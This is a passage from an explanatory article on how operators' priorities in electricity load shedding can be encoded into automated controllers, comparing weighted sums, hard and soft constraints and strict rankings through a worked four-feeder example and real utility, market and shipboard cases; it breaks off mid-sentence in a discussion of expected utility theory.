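# Encoding operators' priorities into automated safety-critical control decisions

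## Load shedding and the priorities operators bring to it

Power grids, industrial plants, large buildings and air traffic all need continuous control. Human operators provide it, and computers do a growing share of the work. Some programs only recommend actions, while others carry them out. Many are optimisers, which search the available actions for the one that scores best on an objective, a quantity the designers chose to minimise or maximise, such as cost, delay or energy not delivered. Operators making the same decision also use their knowledge of which customers must stay on, which manoeuvres cause trouble later and when the usual rule stops making sense. They have written down only part of this knowledge. Encoding operators' priorities means putting it into a form that an automated system can use.

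Load shedding is the deliberate disconnection of electricity users so that the remaining demand matches supply. It is a hard test for encoding operators' priorities because somebody has to lose power, there is little time to decide who, and the choice is partly engineering and partly a judgement about whose loss matters most. Operators treat it as a last resort and seldom use it, but it remains a current threat. McLaughlin (2026), in *Grid operator in US central states warns of potential rolling blackouts*, reported that on 20 July 2026 several power plants tripped during a heat wave in the territory of the Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid across 14 US states. The pool drew on its operating reserves and warned that it could order blackouts, but it did not order any.

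### Why supply and demand must balance

The conventional generators in an interconnected grid all spin in step, and their speed sets the grid's frequency, which is 60 cycles per second (60 Hz) in the United States. Frequency stays constant as long as generators supply exactly as much power as customers draw. *Inertia and the Power Grid* (Denholm, Mai and colleagues, 2020) describes how the grid responds when a large plant fails. Customers keep drawing the same power, and the missing energy comes from the rotation of the remaining generators, which slow down. Their inertia slows the fall in frequency, leaving a few seconds for governors, devices that respond to a generator's speed, to open valves and raise the output of plants with spare capacity. If the extra output is enough, frequency recovers without customers noticing.

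If it falls short, automatic underfrequency relays disconnect preset feeders when frequency drops below set levels, typically after about a fifth of a second. A feeder is a distribution circuit, and a utility usually switches all the users on it together. The relays start to act at 59.3 Hz in Texas. In most of the rest of the country they start at 59.5 Hz, which is less than 1 per cent below normal.

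No person takes part at that moment, but people designed the scheme. Under NERC's *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding*, a standard of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, regional planners draw up the programme and utilities fit the relays. Planners express the shortfall as a fraction of demand:

imbalance = (load − generation) / load

In simulation, the programme must handle imbalances of up to 25 per cent. Frequency must stay above a prescribed curve for 60 seconds, or until it settles between 59.3 and 60.7 Hz. Lincoln Electric System, the public utility of Lincoln, Nebraska, has set its relays to trip 10 per cent of its total load at each of three frequency levels, according to the American Public Power Association's *Electric System Load Shedding Practices and Considerations Amid Increased Extreme Weather Events*.

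An underfrequency relay responds only to frequency, whether its feeder serves a hospital or a row of warehouses. The utility therefore decides in advance who loses power, when it chooses which feeders to fit with relays. In that sense, automated grid control has long had human priorities built into it, in a crude form.

Relays of this kind also address only one sort of failure. On 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost all power. *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), published by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, reports that an expert panel traced the collapse to fast-rising voltage and a cascade of generator disconnections. Automatic shedding operated in both countries, but ENTSO-E (2026) told the press that it could not stop the blackout because the problem was overvoltage. Cutting load can itself raise voltage, and NERC's standard provides separately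 for this side effect.

### Who orders shedding and who carries it out

In manual load shedding, a human operator orders customers to be disconnected, and the process works over minutes to hours. *Managing Periods of Bulk Power System Instability (Part 3)*, an article from MRO, the regional reliability body for the US Midwest, describes two situations that call for it. In the first, the load on a line or transformer exceeds its rating, or is about to. Only shedding load in certain places will help, and the same customers may have to stay off until conditions improve. In the second, a whole region runs short of generation, and operators can usually rotate the outages so that each group of customers is off for only an hour or two.

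The order to shed load normally comes from a reliability coordinator, the body with the highest authority over the security of a regional grid, or from a balancing authority, which keeps supply and demand matched in its area. According to MRO's *Managing Periods of Bulk Power System Instability (Part 2)* (2021), this body calculates how many megawatts to shed, divides them among the member companies by fixed percentages and instructs each to shed its share. The companies pick the circuits, so they generally decide which customers lose power, rather than the body that sets the quantity. They then open the breakers, many of them using software that shows the load on each circuit and handles the rotation, and report the amount they actually shed.

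NIE Networks' *Electricity Supply Emergency Code Northern Ireland* covers prolonged shortages, while other procedures cover sudden ones. Under the code, the government's Department for the Economy directs that rota disconnections begin, the transmission operator SONI specifies how much demand to disconnect, and the distribution company NIE Networks carries out the disconnections. NIE Networks sorts unprotected sites into 18 blocks of nearly equal demand and disconnects the blocks in turn, for nominal periods of three hours.

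This division of labour came under strain in Louisiana on 25 May 2025, when the regional operator MISO found that the loss of one more line could set off cascading outages around New Orleans. According to MISO's *May 25 Transmission Load Shed Event* (2025), it ordered the utility Entergy to shed 500 MW and a neighbour, Cleco, to shed 100 MW, in an emergency that called for corrective action within 30 minutes. Entergy's *May 2025 Load Shed After Action Report* (2025) describes the utility's response. The instruction arrived at 4:20 pm and specified an area, but no lines or substations. Entergy classifies every feeder once a year by how critical its customers are to public safety, and its distribution operators normally cut the least critical first. They started at 4:33 but had shed only 75 MW by 4:39, which was too slow, so the transmission control room told them to stop and opened high-voltage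 breakers instead. It chose each line by how much load it carried and how much opening it would relieve the overloaded line, and avoided places where a cut would make matters worse. Entergy says the team aimed "to curtail the least amount of load possible". At 4:53 the overload fell below MISO's emergency threshold. Entergy's two companies had shed 458 MW, most of it without using the yearly classification.

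Automatic and manual shedding also draw on the same feeders. If operators have already switched off the circuits with underfrequency relays, those relays cannot shed any more load when frequency falls. According to NERC's *Managing Underfrequency Load Shed Obligations and Service to Critical Loads* (2022), utilities therefore keep the two groups of circuits separate as far as they can, and also exclude circuits serving certain critical customers from the manual plan. Each exclusion leaves fewer circuits for rotating outages. In a deep shortage, operators can run out of circuits to rotate, as some in Texas did in February 2021 during what Texas RE's *Extreme Weather Reliability and Compliance* calls the largest controlled load shed in US history.

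### What counts as a priority

An operator's priority is a ranking or limit that operators apply when they choose among actions that the equipment would allow. A physical operating limit, such as a line's thermal rating, a voltage limit or a stability limit, rules out actions that the equipment or the grid as a whole would not survive. The limit that MISO invoked in Louisiana is among the most serious, because violating it could lead to instability, uncontrolled separation of the grid or cascading outages. When operators override a priority, somebody they would rather have spared loses supply, but the consequences of overriding a physical limit do not depend on anyone's preferences.

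In practice the boundary is less clear, because people decide how close to the physical limits they are willing to operate. MISO starts an urgent study when its models show that the loss of one element would load another to more than 125 per cent of its emergency rating. It declares a temporary reliability limit if the study shows a cascade that would cut off more than 1,000 MW of load. Entergy points out that no other US reliability coordinator declares such limits in real time. Physics determines how an overloaded conductor heats up, but the 125 per cent and 1,000 MW thresholds are choices about risk. Anyone who builds an automated controller has to know which limits are physical and which are chosen, because operators may have good reason to relax a chosen margin but not a physical limit.

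Operators' priorities take at least four forms. One is to protect certain loads from being cut. Northern Ireland's code keeps a list of protected sites that the shedding plan is meant to keep supplied, on grounds of critical national or regional need, public health and safety, or the danger of catastrophic damage to valuable plant. A site must also have no standby generator and no possibility of installing one, so a hospital with good generators can be ineligible while a less vital site qualifies. The site normally also needs its own feeder, or one on which protecting it would keep only a marginal amount of other load supplied. Most such lists do not guarantee that a load will never be cut. Northern Ireland promises protection for as long as possible, and Texas's *Critical Natural Gas Guidance* warns that critical status does not guarantee uninterrupted supply.

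A priority ranking sets the order in which loads are shed, but it does not guarantee that any load will stay connected. *Distributed Priority-Based Load Shedding over Time-Varying Communication Networks* (2024) formalizes this order by giving each load ℓ a criticality value C(ℓ) between 0 and 1. Whenever C(ℓ) > C(ℓ′), load ℓ′ is shed before load ℓ. The controller then looks for a set of loads that respects this order and whose combined size meets or exceeds the shortfall. Entergy's yearly classification of feeders serves the same purpose but ranks them more coarsely, by category.

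Other priorities concern how operators act more than who bears the result. Every switching action takes attention and adds complexity, so control rooms prefer plans with few of them. *Towards Efficient Multi-Objective Optimisation for Real-World Power Grid Topology Control* (El Manyari, Fuxjäger and colleagues, 2025) lists five objectives of the European transmission operator TenneT for rerouting power through its network. Two concern the load on the lines, in normal operation and after the loss of any single element. The other three are to change the layout at few times of day, make few departures from the standard layout, and move from one layout to the next in small steps. For each permitted number of changes in a day, the paper's program computes the plan that minimizes the highest line loading. Operators then choose how much relief justifies another round of switching. *Fine-Tuning LLMs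 to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) applies a similar limit to language models that advise operators when public-safety shutoffs take lines out of service. The advice should reduce load shedding while staying within a cap on the number of switching actions.

TenneT's list comes from work on GridOptions, which *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) names as one of the first AI-based decision-support tools in a grid control room. The tool gives operators suggestions, but they keep full control.

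Finally, some rules apply only in certain circumstances. NERC advises utilities against giving all critical loads the same priority, and recommends that treatment depend on the depth and duration of the shedding and on the season. Some critical facilities can go without supply for several hours without harm, and NERC would exempt those only when it expects substantial shedding. A US emergency order of October 2026 is also conditional. Combs (2026), in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*, reported that it authorises directing large-load customers to back-up power if needed.

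### How much a written list leaves to judgement

All four forms can be explicit or implicit. An explicit priority is written in a list, a procedure or a program's objective. An implicit priority is a ranking or limit that operators act on but that is missing from the system's rules or objective. The difference is important for automation because a program can follow only the priorities that somebody has put into it in some form.

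Lincoln Electric System shows how much can remain implicit even in a utility that has done its paperwork. Its policy, which the American Public Power Association reprints, governs both manual and automatic shedding and the restoration of service afterwards. It has two tiers:

- A Tier 1 critical load is a facility that provides or supports fundamental public services with a substantial impact on public welfare or safety. Losing supply for more than two hours could have serious consequences, and service should return as soon as possible.
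- A Tier 2 critical load provides or supports important public services and affects public welfare or safety, but a loss of power would not have the same immediate, potentially detrimental impact.

Staff make a "best judgment" estimate of whether a facility belongs on the list, using these definitions and, where they can get it, advice from the agency that controls the facility. The types of load the utility considers include communications, police and fire services, gas pipeline pumping stations, prisons, the State Capitol, hospitals, nursing homes, dialysis centres, the airport, sewage works and water pumping stations.

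A programmer trying to encode this policy would quickly get stuck. The types of load are not assigned to tiers, so it is unclear whether a dialysis centre belongs with the hospitals or a step below them. Loads within a tier are not ranked either, so the policy offers no way to choose between a hospital and a water pumping station during a shortage. The tiers are distinguished by the words "fundamental" and "important", which two sensible engineers could apply differently. Nursing homes are listed with a note that state licensing laws require them to have a generator for at least part of their load, but with no explanation of how this affects their priority. The policy also classifies facilities, whereas the operator switches feeders, which may supply a Tier 2 clinic along with several hundred homes.

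This doesn't mean the policy is badly written, since a longer one would still have missed what happened in February 2021, when a severe winter storm brought Lincoln the largest load shed in its history. The utility's procedure was to cut power to each group of customers for two hours before rotating to the next. During the storm, staff shortened this to one hour to spare customers the worst of the cold. Neither tier called for the change, because the tiers deal with public services and the people getting cold were mostly at home. The staff evidently held a conditional priority, roughly that no household should go long without heating in extreme cold, and it came to light only because the weather met the condition. They also had a priority about how to shed load, and warned large customers before cutting their power so that they could shut down in an orderly way. The association's report lists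 both measures among those staff took "on the fly". A program built from the written procedure a month earlier would have lacked the one-hour rule, and nothing in it would have shown that something was missing.

### Four feeders and a shortage

Suppose a small network has four feeders, each of which operators can switch only as a whole. One supplies a hospital (4 MW), one a set of water pumps (3 MW), one a housing area (8 MW) and one a factory (5 MW), for a total demand of 20 MW. Neither the hospital nor the pumps have their own generators. Supply then falls from 20 to 13 MW, so operators must shed at least 7 MW. By NERC's formula this is a 35 per cent imbalance, which is more than US automatic schemes must be able to handle, so assume the operators see the shortage coming and have some minutes to choose.

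The four feeders allow 16 combinations, of which 12 free enough power. These five matter most:

| Feeders cut | Load cut (MW) | Load still supplied (MW) | Supply left unused (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital and water pumps | 7 | 13 | 0 |
| Housing | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Water pumps and factory | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Hospital and factory | 9 | 11 | 2 |
| Housing and factory | 13 | 7 | 6 |

An optimiser set to shed as few megawatts as possible cuts the hospital and the pumps, because they are the only combination that exactly matches the 7 MW shortfall. An operator would cut the housing instead, shedding 8 MW and leaving 1 MW of supply idle, because to the operator a megawatt matters more at the hospital than in the housing area. The objective gives both the same weight. It can still be a reasonable choice, and Entergy's engineers aimed to shed the least possible load when they had no time for the feeder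 classification. It works well when the feeders are much alike, but when they differ it fails without warning, because the optimiser still reports a perfect score.

The designers can fix this case by giving the hospital's megawatts a larger weight in the objective, or by making its supply a condition of every solution. They still need to know more about what the operators want than this single choice reveals. Suppose the operators rank the four loads and place the factory lowest, then the housing, then the pumps and the hospital. A controller that treated the ranking as an order of disconnection would cut the factory first, which sheds too little at 5 MW, and then the housing, for a total of 13 MW, although cutting the housing alone would have been enough.

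The length of the shortage matters too. Cutting the factory alone does not free enough power, so the operators cannot rotate the outage between the housing and the factory. If the shortage lasts all day and they protect both the hospital and the pumps without exception, the housing stays off all day. The table shows that cutting the pumps and the factory together would also free 8 MW. If the water tanks hold enough for an hour or two, an operator could restore power to the housing for that time and then swap back. The choice depends on the level in the tanks and the temperature outside. A controller with the pumps on a fixed list of protected loads would exclude this option.

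## Weights, fixed limits and strict rankings

The four-feeder network is small enough to work out by hand what each way of encoding a priority does. Suppose the controller knows exactly how much supply there is, how much each feeder draws and what each cut will achieve. Let Pᵢ be the power that feeder i draws, let xᵢ be 1 if the feeder stays on and 0 if the controller cuts it, and let G be the available supply. Every plan has to satisfy

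Σ Pᵢxᵢ ≤ G

so that the feeders still connected draw no more than the supply. This is the physical limit.

### Weighted sums

In a weighted sum, each feeder gets a weight wᵢ, the cost of losing one megawatt there, and the optimiser looks for the plan with the lowest total cost:

minimise Σ wᵢPᵢ(1 − xᵢ)

With every weight at 1, this optimiser is the same as the one that cut the hospital and the pumps in the 7 MW shortage. If the designers raise the weight on the hospital and the pumps to 1.2 per megawatt and leave the housing and the factory at 1, the result changes. In the same shortage, the penalty for cutting the housing is 8, and the penalty for cutting the hospital and the pumps is 7 × 1.2 = 8.4. The optimiser therefore cuts the housing, as the operators wanted.

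In a 4 MW shortage, a controller using the same weights disconnects the hospital. Cutting the hospital's feeder frees the required 4 MW at a penalty of 4.8, while cutting the factory's frees 5 MW at a penalty of 5. The penalty per megawatt is a fifth higher for the hospital, but the factory's feeder is a quarter larger, so cutting the hospital has the lower total penalty. A designer who tested only the 7 MW case would miss this.

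To find a weight that works, the designers must check every size of shortage. For shortages of up to 3 MW, cutting the pumps has to cost more than cutting the factory, so 3w > 5 and w must exceed 1.67. The strictest requirement comes from shortages of between 8 and 9 MW. Cutting the hospital and the factory would cover such a shortage at a cost of 4w + 5, while cutting the housing and the factory would cost 13, so w must exceed 2. Any weight above 2 spares the hospital and the pumps in every shortage that the other two feeders can cover. If the factory adds a production line, the designers have to recalculate the minimum weight.

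Naval engineers use the same kind of weights for warships, which cannot draw power from a neighbouring grid. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Real-time Hybrid Controls of Energy Storage and Load Shedding for Integrated Power*, simulated a ship with 43 loads. They multiply each load's weight by its rated power and maximise the weighted total that stays in service, which amounts to the formula above. The weights depend on whether the ship's mission is peacetime cruising, a sprint, battle or lying at anchor. When the ship goes from cruising to battle, some non-vital loads become vital. Separate weights for each mission can encode a conditional priority, provided that somebody has foreseen the condition and the controller can identify the current mission.

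What a weight multiplies matters a good deal. An earlier controller from an overlapping team (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2021, *Advanced Load Shedding for Integrated Power and Energy Systems*) leaves out the rated power and maximises Σ wᵢoᵢ, where oᵢ is the fraction of load i that stays in service. The largest special loads have a weight of 8, vital loads and propulsion motors 5, and non-vital loads 2.5. The team tested the controller on a real-time ship simulator and compared it with a simpler scheme that sheds loads in stages: non-vital loads once a generator has been overloaded for 250 milliseconds, semi-vital loads after 2.5 seconds and vital loads after 5 seconds.

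In the test, a main generator tripped and left 60 MW of capacity. The staged scheme cut all the non-vital loads and some of the vital ones. The optimiser kept both groups running and took the power from propulsion, although propulsion had twice the weight of the non-vital loads. It did so because each weight covers a whole load, whatever its size. If a 20 MW motor has a weight of 5 and a 1 MW non-vital load has a weight of 2.5, taking one megawatt from the motor loses 0.25 points, a tenth of the 2.5 points lost by taking it from the non-vital load. A captain might disagree with that choice if the ship badly needed its speed at that moment.

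Nguyen and colleagues define operability as the weighted share of loads in service. Over the ten-minute test, the optimiser scored 0.9973 on this measure and the staged scheme scored 0.829. This is weak evidence that the optimiser served the mission better, because the score uses the same weights as the optimiser's objective. If those weights undervalue propulsion, the score does too. The staged scheme also lost points because it kept cutting load after demand had fallen back below 60 MW.

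The effect of a weight also depends on the other terms in the objective. Vu and colleagues' controller has secondary terms for managing the ship's batteries and supercapacitors, including one that rewards ending each planning period with plenty of charge. When the team raised the weight on that term, the controller shed more load to charge the storage. The team settled on secondary weights between about 0.006 and 0.06.

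The weights also do not determine when loads should be cut. In one scenario, a version of the program that planned the whole ten-minute mission shed a large amount of load at 314 seconds. A version that planned only 30 seconds ahead, using the same weights, kept those loads running until the storage was nearly empty, then made its large cut at 385 seconds.

### Hard and soft constraints

A hard constraint takes the protected loads out of the bargaining. The controller minimises the megawatts cut, as before, but every plan must also satisfy

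x(hospital) = 1 and x(pumps) = 1

A strict ranking cuts the factory in the 4 MW shortage and the housing in the 7 MW shortage. It has no weights to set incorrectly, and adding a production line at the factory cannot put the hospital at risk.

When supply falls to 6 MW, however, no plan can satisfy the constraint, because the hospital and the pumps together need 7 MW. The problem is then infeasible, and the solver returns no plan, not even one that cuts power to the housing and the factory, which any operator would do at once.

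Such cases can occur even in systems designed to handle faults. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Optimization Method for Reconfiguration of AC/DC Microgrids in All-Electric Ships*, required the supply in their ship model to cover all vital loads at all times. They tested every possible position for two and for three simultaneous line faults. The ship could always meet this requirement with two faults, but with three it could not in a little under 10 per cent of cases.

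If a controller has to produce an answer every few minutes, finding no feasible solution is itself a failure. Australia's main electricity market uses a program to set the output of power stations across the eastern and southern states. *Constraint Relaxation*, a procedure of the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), notes that conflicting constraints would make the program fail to solve, and calls this "not acceptable". AEMO therefore attaches a penalty price to every constraint, making each one a soft constraint, which the program may break by incurring the penalty.

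In the four-feeder case, let v be the number of megawatts by which the hospital and the pumps fall short of the 7 MW they need, and let ρ be the penalty per megawatt:

minimise Σ Pᵢ(1 − xᵢ) + ρv

With ρ = 2, the controller spares the hospital and the pumps whenever cutting the other feeders can cover the shortage. When supply falls to 6 MW, it cuts the pumps, the housing and the factory, but not the hospital, for an objective value of 16 + 2 × 3 = 22. The next-lowest value is 25, for a plan that cuts the hospital instead of the pumps. The penalty rate is the same for both, so the hospital stays on only because its feeder is larger. If the pumps drew 4 MW and the hospital 3 MW, the controller would cut the hospital instead.

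This soft constraint is equivalent to a weighted sum. A megawatt lost at the hospital counts once as shed load and ρ times as a penalty, so it has a weight of 1 + ρ. A penalty of 0.2 would reproduce the weights of 1.2 exactly, including their failure at 4 MW. When the penalty is a fixed amount per megawatt, the protection depends on the size of that amount, even though "constraint" sounds firmer than "weight".

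### Strict rankings

A strict ranking, or lexicographic order, needs no exchange rate between one load and another. The controller solves a series of problems, one for each tier. Let f₁ be the megawatts cut in the top tier, f₂ those in the second, and so on:

1. Minimise f₁, and call the result f₁*.
2. Minimise f₂ among the plans with f₁ = f₁*, and call the result f₂*.
3. Minimise f₃ among the plans with f₁ = f₁* and f₂ = f₂*, and continue down the tiers.

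The operators rank the hospital first, then the pumps, the housing and the factory. With 13 MW of supply, the hospital and the pumps stay on, which leaves 6 MW. The housing feeder needs 8 MW, so the housing loses power. The factory needs only 5 MW, so it stays on. With 6 MW of supply, the hospital takes 4 MW, and the remaining 2 MW is too little for any other feeder. This outcome is unpleasant, but the ranking still produces a decision and keeps the highest-ranked load on.

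The table shows which feeders each rule cuts in three shortages. The weighted rule uses a weight of 1.2 for the hospital and the pumps, and the soft constraint has a penalty of 2.

| Rule | 4 MW short | 7 MW short | 14 MW short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | Hospital | Hospital, pumps | Hospital, pumps, housing |
| Weights of 1.2 and 1 | Hospital | Housing | Hospital, pumps, housing |
| Hard constraint | Factory | Housing | No plan |
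| Soft constraint | Factory | Housing | Pumps, housing, factory |
| Strict ranking | Factory | Housing | Pumps, housing, factory |

In the deepest shortage, the plan with the lowest penalty under the weights of 1.2 keeps the factory running and cuts everything else. Its penalty is 16.4, compared with 16.6 for the plan that keeps the hospital running.

A strict ranking is also flawed, because preventing a loss in a lower tier, however large, can never justify any loss in a higher one. For these four feeders, it rules out turning off the pumps and relying on the water tanks for an hour to give the housing some power. Engineers can encode this exception by moving the pumps down a tier while the tanks are full, but only if someone has told them that operators would make this trade-off.

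### Weights that reproduce a ranking

Weights can imitate a strict ranking if they are far enough apart. Keep the housing and the factory at 1 per megawatt, and give the pumps 5 and the hospital 8. Losing each feeder now has this cost:

| Feeder | Power (MW) | Weight | Cost of cutting it | Cost of cutting all lower feeders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | 5 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Housing | 8 | 1 | 8 | 5 |
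| Pumps | 3 | 5 | 15 | 13 |
| Hospital | 4 | 8 | 32 | 28 |

Each feeder costs more to cut than all the lower-ranked feeders combined. The optimiser never saves money by cutting a higher-ranked feeder to keep lower-ranked ones on, so it matches the strict ranking in every shortage. There are only 16 combinations, so the designers could also check them all.

The same method works for any finite set of options, provided the smallest possible difference in a higher tier outweighs the largest possible combined difference in the tiers below. But the weights grow quickly. If every load is the same size and has its own tier, the weights have to run 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. With 66 loads, the highest weight is 2⁶⁵, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁹, times the lowest. Computers normally do this arithmetic to about 16 significant digits, so adding the lowest weight to the highest leaves the highest unchanged.

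Solvers for on-or-off problems commonly stop once their plan is provably within about one part in 10,000 of the lowest possible weighted total. When each tier's weight is double the one below, the top weight passes 10,000 times the lowest at the fifteenth tier. If a deep shortage then forces the controller to cut the top load, a needless cut at the bottom changes the total by less than the solver's tolerance, and the solver may accept it. Weights must grow faster when tiers contain more loads. Ten tiers of seven equal loads each need weights that grow eightfold at every step, making the top weight about 134 million times the lowest.

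Xu and colleagues space the weights of their three tiers by requiring the weight of a vital load to exceed the weight of a semi-vital load multiplied by the largest semi-vital load and divided by the smallest vital one. They apply the same rule to the next pair of tiers and settle on weights of 12, 4 and 1. The rule compares only one load with one other, so it does not guarantee in general that a higher-tier load is kept over several lower-tier ones. Suppose a 4 MW hospital ranks above a set of 1 MW feeders that have a weight of 1. The rule is satisfied if the hospital's weight exceeds 0.25. At a weight of 0.5, the weighted loss is 2 for the hospital and 4 for four feeders, so a 4 MW shortage would cut off the hospital.

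The ship's program uses weights but also searches one tier at a time, from vital loads down to non-vital ones. This protects the ranking and reduces the computation needed. The ship has 36 loads, 12 in each of three tiers, so searching every switch setting would cover 2³⁶ combinations, or about 69 billion. Searching by tier covers at most 3 × 2¹², or 12,288.

The Australian market program shows how far penalties alone can go in a large working system. According to AEMO's *Schedule of Constraint Violation Penalty Factors* (2024), breaking a constraint costs

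penalty factor × market price cap × megawatts of violation

Most factors exceed 1, so the program uses every available power station, however expensive, before it breaks a constraint. If it must break constraints, it starts with those that have lower factors. Requirements for frequency reserves, which are capacity held ready to correct the grid's frequency, have factors between 4 and 10. Limits that keep the network secure against the next failure have factors of 30 for overheating and 35 for stability. Overheating ranks lower because those limits usually allow well over five minutes to respond. Load shedding has a factor of 150, and limits that protect equipment from damage have a factor of 360.

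The list expresses the distinction between chosen margins and physical limits in numbers. The program gives up security margins to avoid a blackout, but sheds load to keep equipment within safe limits.

The factor of 150 for load shedding comes from the same arithmetic as in the four-feeder case. The five services that raise frequency have factors of 4, 6, 8, 9 and 10, which add up to 37. AEMO wanted the program to give up all five services at four generating units before it shed any load, so the factor for load shedding had to exceed 4 × 37 = 148. The ranking would fail in a conflict involving five units, because giving up their services would carry a penalty of 185 and the program would shed load instead.

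AEMO deliberately left the ranking incomplete in at least one place. When it set the constraint violation penalty (CVP) factors for emergency restrictions on generators' offers, it ignored the combined effect of several reserve constraints "to keep the CVP values small". It reasoned that such restrictions are rare and normally apply when demand is high, whereas the conflicting need for extra reserves typically arises when demand is low. This compromise is sensible, but it relies on the belief that the two situations are unlikely to occur together.

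Beliefs of that kind sometimes turn out to be wrong. AEMO also runs a separate market in Western Australia, whose program ranks its constraints in the same way. AEMO's *Urgent Changes to the Dispatch Algorithm* lists three emergency adjustments to the penalties in five weeks of 2025. On 30 October AEMO raised the priority of certain constraints to stop the program from violating safe limits. On 5 November it changed others because the program was switching off plants that should have stayed on at their minimum level to provide reserves. On 4 December it adjusted two of those penalties again, to deal with failures that involve several plants at once, and restored four of the values it had changed in October. It is unclear from the notices whether one correction caused the next problem. But they show that the 4 MW problem occurred in a live system run by experienced engineers, where penalties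 that had given the right order gave the wrong one when a new combination of events came up.

An advantage of soft constraints is that operators can count how often the program relaxes them. The Western Australian rules require a public report every quarter on the number and type of constraints relaxed, and AEMO (2025) is the report for April to June 2025. A constraint that keeps appearing in such reports probably has the wrong limit or penalty.

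### Priority tables in industrial plants

Factories and refineries with their own generators may have less than a tenth of a second to shed load after one of them trips. In the oil refinery that Allen and Lee (2005), in *Flexible High-Speed Load Shedding Using a Crosspoint Switch*, describe, the limit is 80 milliseconds. The controller therefore decides in advance what it would cut. An operator gives every sheddable load, such as a pump or a compressor, its own priority number. Every two seconds, a computer works through 11 possible events, including the loss of each generator and of each line to the public grid. For each event it calculates

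reserve = remaining capacity − remaining load

If the reserve is negative, the computer goes down the priority list and adds up the measured power of the loads until they cover the deficit. It stores the result in a table with a row for each event and a column for each load. When a generator trips, a fast logic processor only has to look up the row and send the signals. The whole sequence took 62 milliseconds in the slowest case.

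Shedding loads in list order is the rule that shed 13 MW to cover a 7 MW shortage in the four-feeder example, where a strict ranking solved tier by tier sheds only 8 MW. The excess is always smaller than the last load the controller picks. In a refinery with dozens of modestly sized motors, that excess is small enough to accept for a rule that operators can follow in their heads. On a network of large feeders, the rule could black out a district unnecessarily.

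The refinery's operators can alter the list, and they also enter the capacity of each connection to the public grid by hand. Allen and Lee mention that operators may enter more than the transformer's rating, accepting an overload to save the production process. These operators therefore partly choose a limit that an outside engineer would have encoded as physical.

A large wastewater plant uses a looser version of the list. *Fast and Reliable Load-Shedding Scheme for Wastewater Treatment Plant* (Akhtar, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022) describes 66 sheddable loads that operators sort into ten groups. The controller takes the groups in order, treats the loads within each group as equals, and chooses among them to trip as few as it can. Ranking ten groups is much easier for operators than ranking 66 loads, and it lets the optimiser choose where they have no preference. Tripping the wrong equipment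 could release untreated water into the river downstream.

Operators can also put a load in group 0, which prevents the controller from shedding it. Control software from Elipse, a Brazilian company, also uses a priority of 0 to mark a load as unavailable for shedding. In its manual, Elipse recommends giving each of the remaining loads a different number, and operators can change the numbers while the system is running. The two systems number these loads in opposite orders. The wastewater plant sheds group 1 first, while in Elipse's software a larger number means a less important load, so load 1 is the most important of those the controller may shed. If an engineer copied a priority list from one system to the other, the controller would shed the more important loads first.

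The zero code is a hard constraint, but it fails differently from the one in the four-feeder example. If operators have protected so much load that the rest cannot cover a deficit, the controller sheds everything on its list and the frequency keeps falling. The designers of the wastewater scheme planned for this by having the controller raise an alarm when the sheddable load would be too small for some possible event. The controller calculates each deficit in advance, so operators still have time to act.

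The criticality values in *Distributed Priority-Based Load Shedding over Time-Varying Communication Networks* are an alternative to both weights and groups. The paper objects that weights set in advance can lose their effect when the priority list or the limits on shedding change, and that retuning them in real time is difficult. Its method adds up all loads at or below a given criticality z:

f(z) = total power of the loads with C(ℓ) ≤ z

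The controller finds the lowest z at which f(z) covers the shortage and cuts every load at or below that level. Suppose the factory has a criticality of 0.2, the housing 0.4, the pumps 0.8 and the hospital 0.9. Then f(0.2) = 5 MW and f(0.4) = 13 MW, so in a 7 MW shortage the controller cuts the factory and the housing, as the refinery's list would. Only the order of the values affects the result. The controller would make the same cuts if the housing were at 0.21 or 0.79, so a criticality of 0.8 does not mean that a load is twice as important as one at 0.4.

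The method is attractive because regions of a grid can agree on z by exchanging messages, without a central computer that knows every load. However, it cuts all loads with the same value together, so it can cut more than necessary. *Distributed Priority-Based Load Shedding over Time-Varying Communication Networks* gives an example where a shortage of 3 units leads to a cut of 5, because two loads share a value and cutting one would have been enough. The paper assigns the job of supplying the values jointly to local authorities, utilities and system operators, and expects that a load's criticality may change during an outage.

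## Priorities under uncertainty and in learned controllers

The calculations for the four feeders so far have treated the supply, the demand and the effect of each cut as certain, but real controllers work from forecasts. A plan that should keep the hospital on can fail because a generator trips or the evening is colder than expected. No available action brings that risk to zero, so operators who want the hospital never to lose power have to decide what "never" means.

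Take the weights that reproduced the strict ranking, 8 per megawatt for the hospital and 1 for the housing. Suppose supply is adequate but the line into the area is overloaded. Cutting the housing relieves the line completely. Leaving the housing on carries a 20 per cent risk that the line trips and cuts off the hospital. Controllers usually compare such options by expected cost, which is the cost of each outcome multiplied by its probability:

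- cut the housing: 8 × 1 = 8
- leave it on: 0.2 × 4 × 8 = 6.4

The controller keeps the housing powered, even though this carries a one-in-five risk of blacking out the hospital. When the outcomes were certain, the same weights gave the hospital priority over all the other feeders combined.

With a hospital weight of w and a risk of p, the two options rank equally when p × 4w = 8, or p = 2/w. At a weight of 8, the controller keeps the housing on at any risk below 25 per cent. For it to cut the housing once the risk reaches 1 in 1,000, the weight must be 2,000, and for 1 in a million, 2 million. With any finite weight, the controller will still keep the housing on if the risk to the hospital is small enough.

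A weight of 2,000 also means that one hospital outage counts as much as 1,000 outages of the housing area. Some operators would accept that figure or argue for another. Others would say that no number of housing outages is as bad as one hospital outage. No finite weight can express that preference, so it needs a different mathematical method.

### Preferences without an exchange rate

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms chooses as if maximising the expected value of a single number assigned to each outcome. Three of the axioms are fairly modest. Completeness requires that any two options can be compared. Transitivity requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Independence requires that mixing two options with the same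 third option, in the same proportions, does not change which is preferred.

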